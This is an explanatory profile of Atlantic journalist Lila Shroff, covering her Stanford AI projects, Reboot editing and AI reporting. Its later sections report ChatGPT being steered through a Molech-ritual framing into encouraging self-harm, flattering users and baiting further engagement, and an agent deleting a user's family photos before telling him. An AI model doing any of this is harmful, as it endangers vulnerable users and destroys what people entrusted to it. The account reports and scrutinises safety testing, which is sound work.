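# Lila Shroff: education, early work on AI and reporting at The Atlantic

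## Stanford, AI policy and Reboot: work before The Atlantic

Lila Shroff is a journalist at The Atlantic, a US magazine, and writes mainly about artificial intelligence (AI). Before reporting on AI, she worked on it as an undergraduate at Stanford University. By the summer of 2023, she had led a student group on AI and the arts, co-written a paper about who controls language models and started a policy fellowship at an AI company.

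Most of that work touched on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. These models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on everything written so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Earlier programs, called n-gram models, also estimated the next token, but they counted how often word sequences of a fixed length appeared in a body of text, as *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) explains.

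Many people know large language models through chatbots such as ChatGPT, which let users converse with them. The term "generative AI" is broader and covers AI that produces text, images, sound or video. Shroff's student group dealt with generative AI in general, while the paper dealt only with language.

### Stanford and the student group

The clearest dated record of Shroff's studies is *Building the Next Generation of AI Scholars*, an article published on July 12, 2023, by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). It describes her as a sophomore in English and symbolic systems, a Stanford degree program that combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. Stanford HAI's *Student Affinity Groups* membership list gives her department as English alone, so it is unclear whether she was taking two degrees or one degree with a second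 subject. Neither Stanford HAI nor Reboot, a publication about technology and society that she joined in 2023, gives her graduation date or final degree.

Her group was part of a program that was new that academic year. Stanford HAI's *Introducing HAI Student Affinity Groups* (2022), dated September 23, said that students from any of the university's schools could form a group around a topic in human-centered AI. The institute would give each group up to $500 a term, meeting space and access to its researchers. Vanessa Parli, who helped direct research there, wanted students to "question the human impact of building or using technology from the start". Applications closed on November 11, and the first groups were due to begin in the winter quarter, roughly two terms before the summer.

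Shroff led her project, "Generative AI and the Future of Creative Expression", with Isabelle Levent, a friend and fellow undergraduate in the symbolic systems program. Shroff wrote fiction and Levent made films. Four graduate students, three of them in computer science, and a research assistant in ethics joined them. Rob Reich, a political scientist, was the faculty sponsor.

The members began their project description, which Stanford HAI still carries, with two recent systems, OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. They wrote that such systems had taken AI from "a problem-solving machine to a generative machine". Commercial products for writers and artists were only beginning to appear, and the members expected that to speed up. They had found no student community at Stanford for the subject. They did not mention ChatGPT, which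 OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, nineteen days after the application deadline, so the group had probably picked its subject before the chatbot made generative AI widely discussed.

Shroff told Stanford HAI that the group wanted to know what it means for a machine to be creative, and how artists see the technology. Much of its work addressed the second question. The members interviewed people who work with both AI and creative expression, and held two workshops for the Stanford community with artists who use AI tools. They also compiled a reading list and surveyed the campus on how much students knew about AI tools in the arts and what they thought of them. The institute's article gives no figures from the survey.

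Shroff told Stanford HAI that artists are in many ways at the front of the anxiety about AI and lost jobs, because developers use their work without compensation to train models that then compete with them. The lack of payment and the competition are separate grievances. An illustrator might object to the unpaid use of her pictures even if the model never cost her a commission, and a license fee would not stop the model from competing with her. Shroff did not propose a remedy for either, but she was encouraged that people were pushing to include more artists in discussions with AI developers and policymakers.

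### "The Model is the Message"

Levent and Shroff also wrote a position paper, "The Model is the Message", apparently titled after Marshall McLuhan's line that the medium is the message. The paper is about the centralization of large language models, meaning that a few companies build the models that many writing tools depend on. Levent and Shroff presented it in Hamburg in April 2023, at a workshop of CHI, a large academic conference on how people use computers.

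The workshop, In2Writing for short, was about writing assistants, software that suggests, completes or rewrites text. Its organizers expected people to adopt these tools faster as new models appeared, and planned to draw up a taxonomy of them (Chang, Chung and colleagues, 2023, *The Second Workshop on Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants*). One organizer, Mina Lee, had the same name as a computer science graduate student in the Stanford group.

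*In2writing*, a set of reading notes on the workshop's accepted papers, outlines the argument. Levent and Shroff saw text-generating models as speeding up a cultural shift. They argued in part that control over language has a political history, that corporations have played and still play a large part in it, and that language models extend that control to the tools people use to produce language. They wanted researchers to study this concentration of power early, so that designers could build writing tools around human values rather than let commercial incentives decide by default.

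The rest of their case concerned homogenization, the tendency of many people's writing to become alike, which they considered in the writing process, the writer and the reader. The notes give little of the reasoning under these headings, but the argument could go as follows. Someone who writes with an assistant spends less time composing and more time accepting, rejecting and editing suggestions. If one model supplies the suggestions to millions of people, they all see the same habits of phrasing as they decide what to write. Writers who accept those phrases often enough may begin to use them unprompted. Readers then see more prose that sounds the same from different writers, and less often find phrasing they would not have thought of.

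Prediction alone does not make language more uniform. Suppose that of every hundred people who finish the sentence "The sky was", sixty write "blue", thirty write "gray" and ten write something more unusual. A program that has learned those odds will write "blue" every time if it always picks the likeliest word, but it will keep the original mix if it picks words at random in proportion to the odds. Much depends on how the model picks among likely words and on any further training it receives, and the company that runs the model decides both. That is a reason to treat corporate control and sameness together, as Levent and Shroff did.

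The two worries are still distinct. If a dozen rival firms sold writing assistants, no single firm would have much control over language, but the prose might converge anyway because the firms would have trained their models on much the same text.

Other researchers have since taken the point about sameness further. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* describes a loop in which models favor common patterns of wording and thought, people who rely on the models for writing and problem-solving adopt those patterns, and the patterns spread into ordinary human discourse. This is a stronger claim than the observation that machine-written text is uniform, because it concerns what people write without a model's help. To test it properly, researchers would have to compare people's unaided writing before and after long use of an assistant.

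In another paper at the workshop, according to *In2writing*, Ibukun Olatunji of Swansea University argued for smaller models built on specialized collections of text, including popular music such as rap. Olatunji thought they could be more accessible and culturally flexible than large models, and could give people more influence over the systems they write with. Small models would certainly spread control more widely, but whether they would keep writing varied is harder to say, and would depend on how many people used each one.

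### Two fellowships in AI policy

By the summer of 2023, Shroff had moved from writing about corporate control of AI to working on how companies govern it. In a short biography for Reboot that year, she described herself as a rising junior and listed two fellowships. At Stanford, she was among the first members of the Technology Ethics and Policy fellowship, and at Credo AI, she was a policy fellow working on "Responsible AI governance efforts".

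The Stanford fellowship is for undergraduates and runs from April to October. According to Stanford Cardinal Service's *Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships*, fellows take a course on ethics, technology and public policy, then spend the summer in a paid post at a technology company, civil society organization, federal agency or congressional office. They also have mentors from those fields. Stanford HAI and the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society sponsor the program.

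Navrina Singh founded Credo AI after nearly two decades of building products at firms such as Microsoft and Qualcomm. The company provides an AI governance platform, which organizations use to measure, monitor and manage the risks of their AI systems, according to *Navrina Singh*, a short biography of the founder. This kind of governance happens inside a company, unlike government regulation. The post gave Shroff, a student who had just argued against leaving the design of language tools to commercial incentives, a view of a business that sells a way to check AI.

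The Stanford program could plausibly have placed Shroff at Credo AI, but this is undocumented. The dates fit, and an undated list from Stanford Ethics in Society, *Tech Ethics and Policy Fellows*, includes two students with placements at Credo AI. Shroff is not on that list, though, and in her biography for Reboot she mentions the two fellowships one after the other without connecting them.

### Reboot

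Jasmine Sun and Jessica Dai founded Reboot in 2020. It publishes a newsletter with weekly essays and interviews, and a twice-yearly print magazine, Kernel. On Reboot's "about" page, the founders describe the project as "reimagining techno-optimism for a better collective future". They reject both the accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, and the Luddites, who resist it. Reboot is a nonprofit run by volunteers, and many of its contributors work in the field they write about.

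In 2023 Sun announced six new members of the editorial board, including Shroff. They joined the two founders on a board of eight that was to shape the newsletter over the following year. The job involved commissioning as well as writing, and each new editor told readers which proposals to send. Shroff wrote for Reboot that she wanted to cover "all things arts, media, and policy". She asked for pieces on artists who explore technology in provocative ways, pieces on media-making tools that people wished existed, and fiction that changes how a reader thinks about technology. These interests are close to the program of her Stanford group, with policy added.

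Sun had asked each editor to name a favorite piece of writing on technology, and Shroff chose the work of Vauhini Vara, a novelist and technology journalist. She singled out "Ghosts", an essay in which Vara experimented early on with using AI as a creative writing partner, and *The Immortal King Rao*, a novel and 2023 Pulitzer Prize finalist that Shroff read as a parallel history of technology. She was also waiting for *Searches*, a collection of essays on language and life online. Shroff wrote that she admired Vara for being good at both fiction and journalism and using each to inform the other. Vara began as a technology reporter at the Wall Street Journal, later launched and edited the business section of the New Yorker's website, and has written and edited for The Atlantic. Shroff was herself writing a short story about memory, aging and art at the time, alongside her policy job.

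It is harder to establish what she then published at Reboot, because neither announcement about the board lists any piece she wrote or edited. The announcements also don't mention work for a student newspaper.

Shroff was on Reboot's board for about a year. Sun announced in 2024 that Shroff and Humphrey Obuobi were stepping down "to pursue other projects". Sun did not say what the projects were, though Shroff's work for The Atlantic dates from the same year. Reboot's "about" page is out of date and still lists the 2023 board, including Shroff and Obuobi.

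## Role and subjects at The Atlantic since 2024

It is unclear when in 2024 Shroff began working for The Atlantic, or in what position. The clearest dated record of her title is from June 5, 2025, when The Intersect (2025), a podcast hosted by Cory Corrine, introduced her as an assistant editor on the magazine's Science, Technology and Health team. Guests usually supply or check these biographies, so the title is probably right for that month. It is also unclear how long she had held it and whether she still does.

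It is also unclear how the job fitted around her degree. In the summer of 2023 she was about to start her third year at Stanford, so she would normally have graduated in June 2025. The podcast biography, from the first week of that month, describes her as a graduate. Stanford holds its main ceremony in mid-June, so either she finished early or the biography called her a graduate a few days before she became one. If she took the usual four years, she was writing for The Atlantic while still a student. The biography gives her subjects as "AI and literature" but doesn't specify her degree.

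The Intersect described her beat as technology, science, health and culture, with a particular interest in the social and cultural effects of AI. The articles that are definitely hers cover a narrower range. Those from April to September 2025 are all about AI, including the one closest to a health story, which starts with a request for headache tips. These are only a handful of her pieces, so it is unclear from them when AI came to dominate her work or whether she ever had another main subject, though what she did at Stanford suggests she may not have.

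### Free chatbots for students

In April 2025 Shroff published "The Gen Z Lifestyle Subsidy", about why AI companies were giving college students free access to their paid products. OpenAI had made ChatGPT Plus, the subscription version of its chatbot, free to students shortly before final exams. Shroff found that Anthropic, xAI, Google and Perplexity had also offered students free or steeply discounted products in recent months. An xAI employee posted details of the company's offer with the message "Good luck with finals".

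Her title refers to the 2010s, when Uber and Lyft used investors' money to sell rides for less than they cost. Young Millennials got used to the apps and kept using them after prices rose. Shroff argued that AI companies could be making the same bet, losing more money now because users who form the habit young may pay later.

The bet depends on how many students subscribe after the free months and how long they stay. As a rough example, suppose it costs a company $10 a month to serve one student, and a subscription sells for $20. Two free months for 100 students cost the company $2,000. Each student who then subscribes brings in $10 a month above costs, so 17 of the 100 would have to pay for a year for the company to recover its money. If only five stay, recovering it takes more than three years.

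The comparison with ride apps is weakest on whether students stay. Most cities had one or two ride apps worth using, while a student in 2025 had offers from at least five AI companies and could switch chatbots in about a minute. But some chatbots keep a memory of past conversations, and a student who has spent a year telling one about her courses and friends may not want to start again with another.

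To show that students were worth pursuing as customers, Shroff quoted OpenAI's vice president of education, who had written in February that college-aged Americans were adopting ChatGPT more than any other kind of user. This is OpenAI's account of its own customers, but only OpenAI has the full figures. Students also used ChatGPT outside their coursework. Brett (2025), in *Open AI and the "The Gen Z Lifestyle Subsidy"*, a post recommending the article to academic librarians, highlighted relationship advice and what to order at a fast-food drive-through.

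Shroff also saw a difference between the two subsidies. Uber was popular because calling a car from a phone is easier than chasing a cab. Chatbots also offer convenience, by speeding up essays and meal plans, but she thought their effects could be more destabilizing. She argued that students signing up for free ChatGPT Plus might be taking exams for jobs that, according to the companies making the offers, will soon disappear.

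### What young people tell chatbots

The June podcast was a 33-minute interview about the same article, but it covered much more than subscriptions. Shroff, who belongs to Gen Z, remembered ChatGPT coming out and spreading very quickly across her college campus, according to Dear Media's write-up of the interview, *What Happens When an Entire Generation Grows Up on AI?*

Corrine and Shroff discussed how attitudes to sharing private information with chatbots differ between generations. Chatbots pose a greater privacy problem than search engines because they give better answers when users provide more detail. Someone going through a breakup might type five words into a search box but tell a chatbot the whole story, with names. The company then holds a transcript and may train later models on it, depending on the product and the user's settings. The more people use a chatbot for advice, the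 more of this material the company has, so giving students free subscriptions can benefit the company even if they never pay.

They also talked about young children who will grow up with chatbots, and about chatbots that deal with other chatbots on people's behalf, to book a restaurant table or write a job application. In a job search, one program could write the cover letter and another could screen it. Corrine framed the show's closing question as whether all this makes life more efficient or takes away people's agency, which does not show how Shroff herself would answer.

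### From students to schools

In *The AI Takeover of Education Is Just Getting Started*, published on August 12, 2025, Shroff (2025) turned from students to schools. Until then, most of the argument about AI in education had been about students using chatbots to cheat and teachers trying to catch them. The subtitle is a question about whether a chatbot wrote your child's report card, which is the teacher's work.

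The two uses also do different kinds of harm, if they do any. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has skipped the practice that the essay was for. With a report card, the risk is to the parents, who read it to find out what the teacher has noticed about their child and learn very little from a fluent paragraph that would suit half the class. Teachers could still dictate a few of their own observations and have a chatbot tidy them up, which would save time without harming anyone.

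### "Chatbait"

The following month Shroff wrote about chatbots that prompt people to keep talking, a practice she called "chatbait", after clickbait headlines. When she asked ChatGPT for help with a headache, it answered, then offered one technique after another, each supposedly quicker than the last. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) gives "Want a 1-minute migraine hack?" as an example of chatbait.

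She also clicked through the profiles of 20 AI characters on Instagram. All 20 messaged her first, according to a passage in NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers*. One opened with "Hey, babe. Miss me?"

The Instagram result is the stronger evidence. Twenty out of twenty is too regular to be a quirk of one character, and it suggests that the platform built the behavior in or at least allowed it. The headache conversation is harder to interpret. Follow-up questions are often useful, and a doctor would ask several, but this one looks like bait because of the order of the answers. If a one-minute remedy exists and works, a person with a headache would want to hear it first. Still, this was one person's conversation, and a chatbot may answer the same request differently the next time. Shroff was careful to write only that chatbots "seem to be using more sophisticated tactics".

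A company's gain from longer conversations has to be indirect, since every reply costs it money to produce and a subscriber on a flat fee pays no more for extra replies. Longer conversations could strengthen the habit that Shroff described in April. They also give the company more text to learn from and, if it sells advertising, more places to put ads.

"Chatbait" is the latest article that is certainly by Shroff. Her subjects in the second half of 2026 are undocumented, but that does not mean she stopped writing.

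### AI agents in The Atlantic

In early 2026 The Atlantic ran two articles on AI agents, "Move Over, ChatGPT" and "The Post-Chatbot Era Has Begun". They fit with Shroff's earlier subjects, but the copies and summaries in circulation have no byline, so the opinions and experiments in them can't be attributed to her. The articles do show where the magazine's coverage of AI was going.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, such as writing and running code, whereas a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. The user gives the agent a goal, and the large language model inside it proposes a first action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out that action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. This repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

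*Claude Code: Move Over, ChatGPT*, from January 2026, examines why people in technology were so excited about Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic. Anthropic had released it as a programming tool early in 2025, and over the winter holidays many people began using it for other things. Alex Lieberman, a co-founder of the media company Morning Brew, used it to build a web app that analyzed nearly a million of his text messages. Shroff, who had no professional programming experience, made a personal website with it within minutes and at least a dozen projects within days. A friend of hers compared ChatGPT to a mechanic who gives advice about your car, and Claude Code to one who fixes it.

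Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, ran the most careful test in the article. He gave Claude Code the raw data from his old paper on mail-in voting, and in about an hour it reproduced his findings and wrote a full paper with charts and a literature review. A doctoral student at UCLA audited the result, and Hall and the student judged that it had only a few minor errors, of a kind a person might make. This is impressive, but it is easier than new research because Hall had already chosen the question and collected the data, and he could check the answer against his original paper.

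Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, went much further. He estimated that the tool had written 10 percent of his code a year before and now wrote all of it, and he saw early signs of "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps making itself better. He also said that Claude had begun to propose what to build. This matters more to his claim than the code-writing, because an engineer who decides what to build and checks the result still directs the work, even if he types nothing. But Cherny is describing his own product, and the article has no independent measure of it.

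The article concluded that Claude Code showed the AI revolution to be real, and that AI had not yet caused widespread job losses but could soon do so. One example was Annika Lewis, who runs a crypto foundation. She had been considering hiring someone to book dental appointments and find places for children's birthday parties, and now hoped to automate much of that work.

"The Post-Chatbot Era Has Begun" followed in February. It mainly argued that Americans had come to have two different ideas of AI. Most people knew it through ChatGPT, Google's search summaries and the clutter on social media, while people in technology were giving agents work that used to take weeks. This was partly because agents usually cost money and can be intimidating to set up, as the writer notes in the passages quoted in Briefly's *The Post-Chatbot Era Has Begun*. The writer ran Claude Code from the terminal, a text-only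 window that few people other than programmers open.

The writer also blamed the technology companies for talking so much about curing cancer or ending the world that a tool for handling spreadsheets sounded dull, according to gu-log's *The Atlantic Declares* (2026), a summary written by an AI agent. The summary calls the writer "he" and gives no name. To try the technology, the writer set up three agents to prepare a briefing on Gen Z's political views. One searched the web, another analyzed data and the third wrote up the findings. The writer checked the facts against the original sources, because Claude Code can make things up, and wrote the article without it.

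Some of the failures in the article were odd, such as agents that could process huge amounts of text yet fail to copy a passage from Google Docs into Substack, a newsletter service. Others were serious. A venture capitalist asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for people who don't program, to tidy his wife's computer desktop, and it deleted 15 years of family photographs. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about old files, but the agent told him about its mistake only after making it.

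## The July 2025 report on ChatGPT's safeguards

On July 24, 2025, Shroff published a test of ChatGPT's safeguards, the training, filters and rules meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers. She found that ChatGPT answered a direct request for self-harm instructions with a crisis hotline, but gave harmful advice to people who reached the subject through questions about an ancient religious rite.

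OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's layers of safeguards, mainly in relation to violence. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for dangerous instructions while still answering neutral questions, such as those about the history of a massacre. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of trouble, using blocklists and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "threat". Trained staff then read the flagged conversations. The user usually has the answer by then, so safety depends heavily on the model's training.

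### How Shroff and her colleagues tested ChatGPT

The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) began with a reader's tip. A man had been watching a show that mentioned Molech, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice, and asked ChatGPT for cultural background. He then asked it for a ritual offering to the god, and the result alarmed him. The magazine did not name him because he feared professional consequences, though he said he didn't work in the tech industry.

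Shroff then tried to get similar results herself. She asked for help with an offering to Molech, and ChatGPT listed several possibilities, including one that involved blood. She said she wanted to make a blood offering and asked about doing so on her own body. ChatGPT gave her specific advice on injuring herself, and when she wrote that she was nervous, it offered a calming exercise and encouraged her to go ahead.

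Two of her colleagues got similar results in separate chats. All three got them repeatedly, on both the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, in conversations that began with harmless questions about demons and devils. The answers encouraged several kinds of self-mutilation and included detailed instructions for sacrificing large animals. ChatGPT also kept offering more, such as a printable file or another ceremony, and told the user what to type to get it. Shroff called this "chatbait" in September.

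The evidence on murder is weaker than the headline implies, and much weaker than the findings on self-harm. One colleague asked whether a person can honorably end someone else's life, and ChatGPT answered "Sometimes, yes. Sometimes, no", then described how to behave toward the victim. The answer is appalling, but the exchange that Shroff printed contains no method of killing.

Shroff sent portions of the conversations to OpenAI and asked for an interview, which the company declined. *ChatGPT Gives Instructions for Dangerous Pagan Rituals and Devil Worship*, a summary and reader discussion on the technology news site Slashdot, reports that OpenAI told The Atlantic it was focused on addressing the issue. The copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lacks that statement, so the magazine may have added it after publication. Shroff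 also disclosed that The Atlantic has a corporate partnership with OpenAI.

### OpenAI's policy

Shroff compared the results with OpenAI's own rule that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The rule comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. In the April 11, 2025 version, it is a platform-level rule, so neither users nor developers building on the model can switch it off. The assistant should also tell the user that people and resources can help, and advise seeking immediate help if the danger is imminent.

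OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who asks outright about ways to commit suicide. The correct response in the example is a sympathetic refusal that includes a crisis line, and Shroff got a similar response when she asked directly. The ritual conversations were less like the example, but they clearly broke the rule, which makes no exception for religious settings.

Other parts of the document may have made those conversations harder to handle. In mental health discussions, OpenAI wants the assistant to be warm and nonjudgmental and never to quit the conversation. It also wants the assistant to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior". When one of Shroff's colleagues admitted to being nervous about a blood offering, ChatGPT called the nerves a healthy sign of taking the practice seriously. The reply was about as supportive as OpenAI asks for, but it gave advice that the policy forbids.

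### Why the safeguards failed

Shroff explained that large language models learn from much of the text on the internet, which she presumed includes material about demonic self-mutilation. Companies then add safeguards, but they can't easily anticipate every way people will approach a subject. She called the safeguards "porous", and her best evidence is the contrast with the direct request.

The way these models predict text supports her account. After pages of chat about altars and offerings, more of the same is a likely continuation, and a refusal would be an abrupt change. Training can still make the model refuse, but only if the model has learned to recognize the danger in that setting.

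The origin of the ritual language is less certain, since Shroff did not trace any passage to a source. Little firsthand writing about the worship of Molech survives, so ChatGPT probably drew on later occult writing, fiction, or both. If some of the wording came from a fantasy game, the grand names for the ceremonies would seem less sinister, but that would explain only the style. ChatGPT would still have advised a user on injuring her own body and, unlike a game's rulebook, replied when she said she was nervous.

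Shroff partly blamed sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and go along with them. Her experiments suggested to her that ChatGPT's "top priority is to keep people engaged in conversation". When one colleague told ChatGPT that it would make a good cult leader, it offered her a new ritual to protect her from following any voice blindly. ChatGPT did try to keep the conversations going, but this doesn't show that OpenAI wanted it to do so to increase engagement. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like agreement, so training to please users could produce the same behavior.

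She also argued that a chatbot is riskier than a website with the same material. People on Wikipedia or YouTube can judge a page by the site it is on, and others can report it. A conversation with ChatGPT is private, and, in Shroff's words, "a user can spiral in isolation".

### How much the test can show

Three people got such answers in separate conversations, so the failure was not a single accident or a quirk of one account. The man who sent the tip was the only one of the four who hadn't set out to find a fault, but Shroff gave few details of his conversation, so it is unclear how much he had to press ChatGPT.

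The test doesn't show how often ordinary users have dangerous conversations, which depends on how often people start conversations on such topics and how often those then go wrong. If one conversation in a million were about ritual offerings and half of those turned dangerous, a billion conversations would include 500 dangerous ones. If only one in twenty turned dangerous, there would be 50. Shroff's results support the higher share, but she didn't report how many attempts she and her colleagues made or how many ended in a refusal. The results also don't show how often people start such conversations, and she acknowledged that very few queries were likely to lead so easily to such answers.

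Either the religious subject or the length of the conversation may explain why ChatGPT gave a hotline in one case and harmful advice in the other. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged by early September that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. Shroff did not write whether she made her direct request in a new chat or late in an old one. She could have separated the two causes by asking directly at the end of a long chat about gardening, and asking about a blood offering in the first message of a new one.

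A later retest would also have helped. For *Sexting with Gemini* (2025), published in The Atlantic the week before, Shroff posed as a 13-year-old to test the protection against sexual content in the teen version of Google's chatbot. The protection failed at first but worked when she tried again a couple of weeks later, after Google had strengthened it. She reported no similar retest of ChatGPT.

The problem was probably not confined to demonology. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) also found that ChatGPT gave young people dangerous advice, on eating disorders and substance abuse as well as self-harm. Like Shroff's work, the advocacy group's research is about what a chatbot will produce. Real conversations are better evidence of what happens to people who use one in earnest. In a Stanford-led study of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users, chatbots often encouraged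 or facilitated self-harm and reinforced delusions, and at least one user died by suicide, according to the OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026). Nineteen people are too few to show how common such harm is among all users, especially if they took part because something had gone wrong.

### Reception

The story spread quickly, partly because it involved devil worship. The blog post *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (ayjay, 2025) borrowed the story's headline the day it came out and joked that it needed a soundtrack. Greyman-Kennard covered the story for the Jerusalem Post in *ChatGPT gave instructions for devil worship, self-harm, and murder*.

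*ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, connected the finding to reports of people whose delusions had worsened during long conversations with chatbots. Shroff had made the same connection. Landymore was most alarmed by how little effort the test took, but his retelling goes straight from Shroff's request for an offering to the advice on self-injury. It omits that ChatGPT first suggested blood in a list of offerings and that Shroff then said she wanted to make a blood offering.

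Slashdot readers were more skeptical. Several called the story a moral panic and compared it with earlier scares about Dungeons & Dragons and heavy metal. Their criticism was fair to the extent that it concerned the headline, since devil worship is legal and a hymn to Satan injures nobody. It was weak as an objection to the findings on self-harm, which would be just as serious if the god were invented. Another reader asked whether ChatGPT would be as helpful with dangerous Christian practices such as self-flagellation. Testing this would have been useful because it could have shown whether the safeguards were weak on one obscure subject or on religion generally.

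Some readers also argued that ChatGPT had only repeated what anyone could find online. One reply was that the original texts don't generally encourage readers to try the rituals, and that a web page can't respond to a person's hesitation with reassurance.

The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1149* and dates it July 22, 2025, the Tuesday of Shroff's own conversation. Software classified it as unintentional exposure to toxic content. The entry names ChatGPT users as the people allegedly harmed, although Shroff did not report that the man who sent the tip or any of the journalists was harmed. Her article is the only report attached, so the entry does not independently confirm her findings.

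### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has changed its handling of self-harm several times since the article, but it has published nothing linking the changes to Shroff's work. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards for people in distress.

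OpenAI reported the change closest to Shroff's finding in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026). The company said it had trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation and to interpret ordinary-looking requests in light of them. In rare, serious cases, a separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier chats that ChatGPT can use in later ones for a limited time.

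In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. That is hard to judge without a starting figure, because it could mean ChatGPT went from responding safely in 40 percent of test cases to 60 percent, or from 60 percent to 90. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates would not describe ordinary use.

It is also unclear how well the new training would work on a conversation like Shroff's. OpenAI describes looking for earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, and someone curious about a god from a television show shows neither. The first clear sign might be the question about her own body, and a model that treated it as a warning, regardless of the religious setting, would have stopped the conversation in time.

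A week earlier, OpenAI had begun to introduce an alert for people close to the user, which it described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user names another adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and the contact may then get a short message that includes none of the conversation. The alert doesn't help users who haven't set it up in advance, and *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported in September that the setup could be difficult for someone in crisis.

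Teenagers have had a similar system since the fall of 2025, when OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent to signs of acute distress. In October 2026, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that protections promised in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as described (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Four days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts to parents had failed too.
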